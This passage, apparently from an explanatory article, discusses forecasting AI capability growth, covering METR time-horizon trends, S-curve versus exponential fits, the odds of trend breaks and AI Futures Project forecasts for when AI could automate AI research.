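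This is good evidence that progress sped up, at least in programming and mathematics, but weaker evidence about 2028. Epoch AI knew about reasoning models when it chose to split the data, whereas a forecaster in early 2024 did not. A six-month test also can't do much to separate trends that are still within a factor of 1.5 of each other when it ends.

### What pooling cannot add

Partial pooling helps with forecasting by giving more stable estimates of the trend's parameters and of how far AI models typically fall from the trend. But the data include no future AI models, so the trend after the last release date depends on the equation the analyst chose. Adding more runs by existing AI models would narrow the forecast's uncertainty range without making that equation any more likely to hold.

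In a test on past data, Ho and colleagues extrapolated their capability scale from September 2024 and found that the forecast would have slightly underestimated later progress. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, that same month, so a better fit to earlier AI models would not have revealed the change in trend. Applying the same simple extrapolation to their later data, they forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They caution that the method does not account for what is driving the trend.

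Ceilings are just as hard to forecast. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's horizons and got a much lower error than with exponential growth, although it describes its comparison with METR's simpler curve as not rigorous. It forecast a plateau in the near future. METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. If a horizon follows a logistic curve over time, growth has slowed by only 10% so far if the ceiling is 10 times the present value, and by 1% if it is 100 times. An interval from 107 to 161 days for the doubling time is far too wide to distinguish the two. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November gives no sign that the plateau has begun.

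A forecaster could let the growth rate change again, which would widen the intervals. But the rate of such breaks is hard to estimate because the data contain about one clear break in seven years. If breaks happen at a constant rate of one every seven years, the chance of another within three years is 35%. If the rate is unknown and has a flat prior, the chance is 51%. Neither calculation shows whether the next break would speed up or slow down progress.

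Kwa and colleagues leave such changes out of their own forecast for when AI will reach a one-month horizon. Its 80% interval is about two years wide and centres on mid-2029. They say that most of their uncertainty comes from possible future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work. In January 2026, Kwa gave the example of a parameter in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies when AI might automate AI research. The parameter controls how sharply growth in horizons accelerates. Changing it can move the forecast arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and METR has little data on its value.

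Forecasters therefore look for evidence elsewhere. *METR Time Horizons* estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026 and expected a return to the older pace, roughly threefold, in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains AI models by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing budget. The essay also said that AI models might speed up research enough to accelerate growth further. Growth had not returned to the older pace by November 2026.

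The second possibility strongly influences the forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, all changed their forecasts in response. They now expect AI that makes human researchers unnecessary at an AI company to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow AI development. In August, the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.
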